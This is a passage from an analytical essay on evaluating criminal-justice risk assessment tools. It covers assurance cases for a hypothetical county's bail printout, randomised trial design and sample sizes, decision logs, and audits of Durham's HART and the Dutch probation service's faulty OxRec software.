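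The right to be heard is also part of American due process. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a plurality of the US Supreme Court found a violation when a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin court distinguished Loomis's case because he had seen his scores and the answers behind them. But a score is hard to challenge without knowing how the tool calculates it. Because the PSA's points are public, Cole's lawyer can show exactly how much the missed hearing added to his score. A lawyer who found a mistake in a COMPAS answer could not work out how much it changed the score.

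A hearing also has to give the defendant a real chance to change the decision. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Their decisions would satisfy Virginia's rule because a person made them, but the defendants had little opportunity to correct or explain anything.

These are good reasons to keep a human decision maker, and Green does not propose removing one. But they are weaker reasons to give a judge a risk score, because the judge can listen to a defendant, weigh his circumstances and explain the decision without the score.

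## Assurance of decision support

*Assurance* means gathering evidence that a system meets stated requirements in the setting where people use it, and presenting it so that an outsider can check it. Laws on human oversight determine who makes the decision. An authority that wants to keep a risk tool also needs to show that the decisions made with it are good.

Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants present such evidence in an *assurance case*, which has three parts. A *claim* is a statement that could be false, such as "the printed scores are correct". *Evidence* is whatever bears on the claim, such as 500 scores that a clerk has recalculated by hand. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument would fail if the 500 scores came from a test version of the software, because they could all be correct while the court's printouts were wrong.

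### What the case has to cover

A supplier can vouch for a formula, but an authority has to vouch for the formula together with the software that runs it, the rule that turns scores into advice, the officials who receive the advice and the setting they work in. A change in any one of these can change the results. When Kentucky added a recommendation without changing its formula, judges' bail decisions shifted at once. In the RAND study, judges differed widely in how often they followed a tool's advice to release. In Virginia, many judges had nowhere suitable to send people the tool identified for diversion.

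An assurance case applies to one place and goes out of date. A county has to re-examine how judges respond and who gains and loses when it changes a cut-off, and it has to recheck the scores when it installs new software.

### A case for one county

Linden, an invented county, has four courthouses and 8,000 first bail hearings a year. It plans to give judges a printout with a risk score and a recommendation of either release or cash bail. It hopes judges will stop requiring cash bail from defendants with low scores. Before it starts, the county board decides that a needless cash bail is half as bad as a release that ends in a missed hearing or a new arrest. The weight *w* in the formula for classification risk is therefore 0.5.

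| Claim | Evidence | Measure | Result that suspends use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is valid in Linden | Two years of local cases; 500 live scores recalculated by hand | AUC; gap between stated and actual failure rates; share of scores miscalculated | AUC below 0.60, a gap above 5 points at any score, or any calculation error that recurs |
| Judges see the advice and understand it | Software records; a short test with sample printouts | Share of hearings in which the judge opened the printout before deciding; share of test answers that are right | Either share below 80% |
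| The advice changes decisions as intended | A trial that withholds the printout at random | Difference in release rates at each score, with and without the printout | No rise for low scorers after 4,000 hearings, or a clear fall at any score |
| The changed decisions are better | The same trial, with a year of follow-up | Change in false negatives plus 0.5 × change in false positives | A clear rise, or a result that rules out a gain of 20 per 1,000 hearings |
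| No group is worse off | The same trial, split by race, sex, age and courthouse | Change in cash bail and in errors for each group, against the same group without the printout | A rise for any group that chance does not readily explain |
| The effects last | The printout withheld from one hearing in ten, every year | Difference in release rates with and without the printout | No detectable difference two years running |

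Another county could justify different limits. Linden has to write down its limits before the results arrive, because afterwards someone will find a reason to excuse almost any figure.

Officials can open a printout without understanding it. Dutch probation staff use one tool for reoffending in general and others for sexual offences, and "high" means different things on different tools. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), "high" starts at a 50% chance of any reoffending on the general tool. On the Static-99R, a common sexual-offence tool, it starts at 19.6%, and the software doesn't show staff the percentage. A test of whether Linden's judges understand a score could have them estimate how many of 100 people with that score will miss court.

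The third claim may worry judges who value their independence, since a target for how decisions should change looks like an instruction. Linden can address most of this worry by applying the limits only to the printout, not to any judge. A judge who ignores every recommendation has done nothing wrong, but if all the judges ignore them, the county should stop paying staff to produce them. Some pressure will remain because judges will know what the county hopes for, and the Kentucky reform suggests that a recommendation works partly by changing what a judge can be blamed for. A county that considers any such pressure improper should show judges only the scores, without recommendations.

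Whether the changed decisions count as better depends on the weight the board gave to false positives. Suppose the printout leads to the release of another 100 people in every 1,000 hearings, and 20 of them miss court or offend. False negatives rise by 20 and false positives fall by 80. With a weight of 0.5, the weighted error total changes by 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20, which is the gain Linden wants. With a weight of 0.25, the total would not change.

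"No group is worse off" is also only one of several requirements a county could choose. If the printout cuts the rate of cash bail by six percentage points in the north of the county and two in the south, neither area is worse off, but the gap between them may have grown. A county that objects to wider gaps needs a separate claim that the gap does not widen.

### Introducing the tool in stages

Linden could begin by running the tool on every live case for six months without giving the scores to anyone in court. Staff would recalculate a sample by hand to find faults before a faulty score reaches a judge. The county would also get a record of what its judges decide when they have never seen the tool, though the selective labels problem would remain.

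For a few weeks after that, judges could write down a decision, open the printout and then confirm or change what they wrote. This routine can alter behaviour, so Linden should not base its main estimate on it. It is a good way to discover misunderstandings, for example when a judge changes her decision only if the printout is harsher.

The main evidence comes from withholding the printout at random, as Dane County did. Linden runs the trial because it does not know whether the printout benefits defendants, though people may object that withholding it denies some of them a benefit. Dane County's final results showed little sign that defendants without a printout had lost anything. Where a rating brings protection, as Spain's VioGén ratings do, a police force could rate everyone and randomise something smaller, such as which of two defensible cut-offs applies.

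A trial could add a third group of hearings in which the judge sees the scores but not the recommendation. This would separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendation, which the Dane County trial could not do. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method extends to more than two groups, though each extra group needs as many cases as the others.

Judges may also behave differently because they know somebody is studying them. If they take more care over every case, this affects the comparison little, because they do so with and without the printout. Extra attention to the printout is harder to deal with, because a judge may read it closely during the study and stop when the researchers leave. The study would then overstate the printout's later influence. This is one reason for Linden to keep withholding it from one hearing in ten.

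A judge who sees half the printouts may learn to guess what is in the other half. Linden can reduce this problem with a *staggered introduction*, in which whole courthouses switch over on different dates and a lottery decides the order.

| Courthouse | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hill | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
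| Quay | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Park | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In each quarter, the courthouses still waiting for the printout show what would probably have happened without the tool. A new police policy or a cold winter should affect all four courthouses, so the researcher does not mistake its effect for the tool's. Every courthouse eventually gets the printout, which makes the plan easier to defend in public.

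Randomising the order in which courthouses switch over makes the test much weaker. Four courthouses can switch over in only 24 different orders, so in a permutation test the most striking result possible has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck, or about 4%, which only just passes the usual 5% standard. With three courthouses there are six orders and the figure is 17%, so no result could pass. A county with few courthouses should randomise by week or by case instead, or join with its neighbours.

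### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose 25% of defendants are arrested again without the tool, and Linden wants to know whether the printout lowers that to 22%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.25 and 0.22, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3591 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,100 cases per group.

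Linden hears 6,200 cases in a little over nine months, then has to wait a year for the last outcomes. A county with 1,000 hearings a year would need more than six years to hear as many. Smaller effects require many more cases. Detecting a fall half as large, from 25% to 23.5%, takes about 12,800 cases per group.

Even a three-point fall may be optimistic. In Dane County, the printout raised agreement with the tool by 5.6 points. If advice changes about that share of decisions, the rate would fall by three points only if more than half of those changes prevented an arrest.

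Influence is much easier to detect than benefit. A trial needs only about 860 cases per group to detect a rise in judges' agreement with the advice from 70% to 76%. If judges are ignoring the printout, Linden could find out early and end the trial.

Linden's fourth claim concerns the change in errors, which is harder to estimate precisely than a rate of new arrests. With 1,891 cases, the Dane County analysis had a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Cutting that to three points would take roughly 10,300 cases, or more than 15 months of Linden's hearings. A trial that stops sooner may well find no significant difference, and supporters and critics of the tool will both say the result supports them. The argument in the assurance case has to rule this out by stating in advance that a margin wide enough to include both a worthwhile gain and a serious loss supports neither side.

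The problem is worse for small groups. If a minority makes up 10% of defendants, Linden would need nearly eight years to collect 3,100 members of that group in each half of the trial. After two years, Linden would have about 800 in each half. If 30% of them face cash bail, the margin of error on any change is about 4.5 points. An honest case could then claim that the printout had probably not raised the group's cash bail rate by more than about five points, but not that the group was no worse off.

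### What a decision log must hold

None of these measures is possible unless the court keeps the right records from the first day. For each hearing, the log needs:

- the case, the date and a code for the official
- every input to the score, where it came from and who corrected it
- the version of the formula, the software and the policy rule
- the scores and the recommendation, including those that nobody in court saw
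- whether the official received the advice, and the random draw that decided this
- when the official opened the advice, and any decision recorded beforehand
- the final decision, with its conditions and any sum of money
- the official's reason for departing from the advice
- dates of release, hearings attended and missed, new arrests, and the date on which follow-up ended
- race, sex and age, held separately for the analysis of groups.

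The official's reason matters because, without it, good and bad overrides look the same on file, as Cole's case showed. Once officials have recorded reasons for a few hundred people who, like Cole, missed court through illness, the county can find out whether such people do better than their scores predict. Officials should also give reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree with the advice. If only overrides take extra effort, the form will discourage them.

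A log with a code for each judge can easily become a league table. If 20 equally skilled judges each released 300 people, of whom 15% on average went on to miss court or offend, the highest and lowest rates among the judges would typically differ by nearly eight percentage points through luck alone. A newspaper that printed the ranking would be publishing chance differences, and the judges at the bottom would have a reason to detain more people the next year. Ranking judges by override rate would be no better, since override rates did not predict performance among the 62 bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied.

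But that study also found lasting differences between judges, so destroying the codes would lose useful information. An independent analyst could keep the key to the codes, publish the spread of results without names, and privately give each judge her own figures with their margin of error. Courts should settle these rules before they collect any data, because judges who fear being ranked have good reason to refuse to take part in a research trial.

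### Durham's HART

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to sort people in custody into low, medium and high risk. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reports that the tool used 34 categories of data, including age, gender and offending history. The force was removing some of the postcode data, which can stand in for a person's social background.

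Durham ran a version of the unseen stage. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports that the force first tested the model in 2013 and compared its forecasts with two years of reoffending before the planned launch. The reported accuracy was 98% for low-risk forecasts and 88% for high-risk ones.

Later figures were less favourable. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* describes a preliminary comparison between HART's forecasts and those of custody officers. The comparison covered people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, with two years of follow-up.

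| | HART | Custody officers |
|---|---|---|
| People who returned for a serious offence and had a high-risk forecast | 89.8% | 81.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that proved right | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| All forecasts that proved right | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The 78.8% is far below the 98% reported before the launch, though the two studies may have counted different things as a correct forecast. The top row also needs care, because a model can identify more of the people who go on to commit serious offences simply by rating more people as high risk, and HART's designers regarded a low rating for a future serious offender as the worst mistake. Overall, the model and the officers were right almost equally often.

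All of this concerns the first of Linden's six claims. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) also assessed the model's accuracy. None of this evidence covers the decisions officers made with HART's help. Much of it also came from people with a stake in the tool. Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and her thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, led the Cambridge team that helped build HART. Insiders know the system best and can do honest work, but an assurance case is stronger if someone without a stake has tried to find flaws in it.

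Urwin and Barnes also co-wrote, with Oswald and Grace, the best-known legal proposal for such tools, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). Under British public law, a public body that interferes with people's rights may have to show that the interference is proportionate to the benefit, but nobody knows the benefit of an untested tool. The paper therefore proposes "experimental" proportionality, which would allow a force to use an unproven algorithm in a controlled way for a limited time. It also argues that some decisions affect people so gravely that algorithms should have no influence on them.

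Permission of this kind would allow the field trial that Green's proposal leaves out. It would also help Linden deal with a result that is neither good nor bad enough to trigger any of its limits. If permission expires on a fixed date, the county has to stop unless it can make a positive case for continuing.

The experiment has to run long enough to collect the cases it needs. A force that used its tool on 100 suspects a month would need more than five years to reach 6,200, and an experiment that long would hardly count as time-limited. To finish sooner, several forces would have to run one trial together, using the same software and the same rule.

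### Checklists and public records

Oswald and colleagues also drew up a checklist for police called ALGO-CARE, which stands for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. The "advisory" heading covers whether an officer keeps real discretion. A force can answer that from its policy documents, but the answer will describe what officers are allowed to do, and Linden's case depends on what they actually do.

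Public records of algorithms are similarly limited because they contain the public body's own description of its tool, which may be out of date or wrong. The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common form for describing a tool, its data and the part staff play in the decision. These records let outsiders learn that a tool exists and ask for the evidence behind it.

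The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping includes describing the setting and the people affected, so a court that followed the framework would have to consider more than the algorithm itself. But the framework sets no pass marks, and a county could complete every step without comparing decisions made with and without the algorithm's advice.

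### The Dutch probation service and OxRec

The most thorough recent audit of both a tool and its use comes from the Netherlands. Probation staff there advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have had to complete OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the probability of reoffending within two years and rate the risk as low, medium or high. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year.

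The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid read the program code and found that OxRec had never worked as its developers intended. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published formula for general reoffending.

The Dutch adaptation of OxRec introduced two further faults. The Dutch had dropped the question about severe mental illness, so the tool scored everybody as if they had none. They had also dropped migration background, for good legal reasons, but the formula still gave each person 30.75% of the points for it, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners used to develop the tool.

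To estimate the damage, the inspectorate ran the faulty and the correct versions on every possible combination of answers.

| Rating compared with the correct one | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the simulated combinations of answers therefore received a wrong rating for general reoffending. The share of people who receive a wrong rating could be higher or lower, because the simulation gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Men and women, for example, appear equally often, although most people on probation are men. Multiplying 43,500 by 21% to estimate 9,000 wrong ratings a year would therefore be unjustified. The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), blurred the distinction between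 combinations and people by referring to about a quarter of recommendations.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors arose when the software was set up locally, without the developers' involvement. This is a fair defence of the original formula with regard to the swap, but it does not explain all of the 21%, because the inspectorate attributes the 30.75% to the developers.

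Validating OxRec before the launch did not prevent the service from using the wrong formula. Researchers tested the tool on Dutch data and found an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. That AUC applies only to the formula they tested, and staff were using a different one. Eleven of the 13 questions also had new definitions. In Sweden, for instance, a person counted as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch version also counts volunteers and people looking after children. The service could have caught the swapped formulas in an afternoon by entering a few made-up cases with known correct scores.

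#### How staff used the scores

Staff agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. The inspectorate acknowledges that this figure cannot show whether they would have decided differently without the tool. It looked for other evidence of how much staff relied on OxRec, and several findings suggested they relied on it too much. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software showed OxRec's result immediately before asking for a final rating, which encourages people to start from the tool's answer. Some of the five staff the inspectors interviewed gave OxRec as much weight as their own view, or let it settle doubtful cases. Others said they could certainly depart from it.

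Five interviews are weak evidence about an entire service, and a podcast records what trainers said but doesn't show what listeners did. The service could have collected much better evidence with almost no extra effort. Under its policy, staff were already supposed to form their own view and compare it with OxRec. If the software had required them to enter that view before seeing the advice, the log would contain several hundred thousand pairs of ratings from before and after the advice.

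The tool's results also reached judges. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec, but they did not study how it affected the advice or the sentences. In the government's reply, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the responsible minister regrets the errors and says nobody can establish afterwards whether they changed the advice staff gave, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed.

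He is right about any individual case, but it may be possible to estimate the average effect. The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025, so people with identical answers received different ratings before and after the correction. Suppose that OxRec rated a certain kind of person "low" before the correction and "medium" after it, and that staff rated 60% of such people "low" before and 35% after. The false rating would have changed about 25 final ratings in every 100. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed that autumn. If news of the inspectors' findings had already made staff more sceptical of the tool, the estimate would be wrong.

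#### Stopping the tool

The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool another 25,000 times in those seven months. The ministry says that a responsible pause needed careful preparation. Linden's table is meant to prevent this delay, since a county that agrees in advance what will suspend a tool also has to plan how to work without the tool. The Dutch fallback turned out to be simple. Staff still make a structured assessment, and a colleague checks it.

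The service kept using three tools for sexual offences because the inspectors had found no faults in their software. But it had no evidence that two of them, the Stable-2007 and the Acute-2007, had been validated in the Netherlands. Staff agreed with the sexual-offence tools in 82.1% of cases, even more often than with OxRec. A missing validation study is less alarming than a swapped formula, but it leaves the first claim in any assurance case unsupported.

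Possible discrimination is still under review. OxRec uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, both of which can stand in for ethnic origin. The probation service once defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate treated this small effect as a reason against using the score, because the test applied by the Dutch human rights institute requires a factor of this kind to improve the tool substantially, and one that hardly changes the result is unlikely to do so. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that the two factors might discriminate indirectly and said that the service was looking into it.

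The inspectorate thinks OxRec is an AI system, but the service thought it was not. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The classification determines which legal duties apply, but OxRec needs assurance either way, because a swapped formula does the same harm whether or not the tool counts as AI.

Outsiders could not have learned any of this from the public record. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed in December 2025, has an empty impact assessment field. In May 2026, three months into the pause, it still listed the tool as "In use".

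The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec after making its improvements, and has promised to update parliament in autumn 2026. A restart would be a rare opportunity to study the tool's effects by introducing it to offices in a random order and having staff enter their own rating before seeing the tool's. The service handles enough cases to collect 6,200 in under two months, but would then have to wait two years to see who reoffended.
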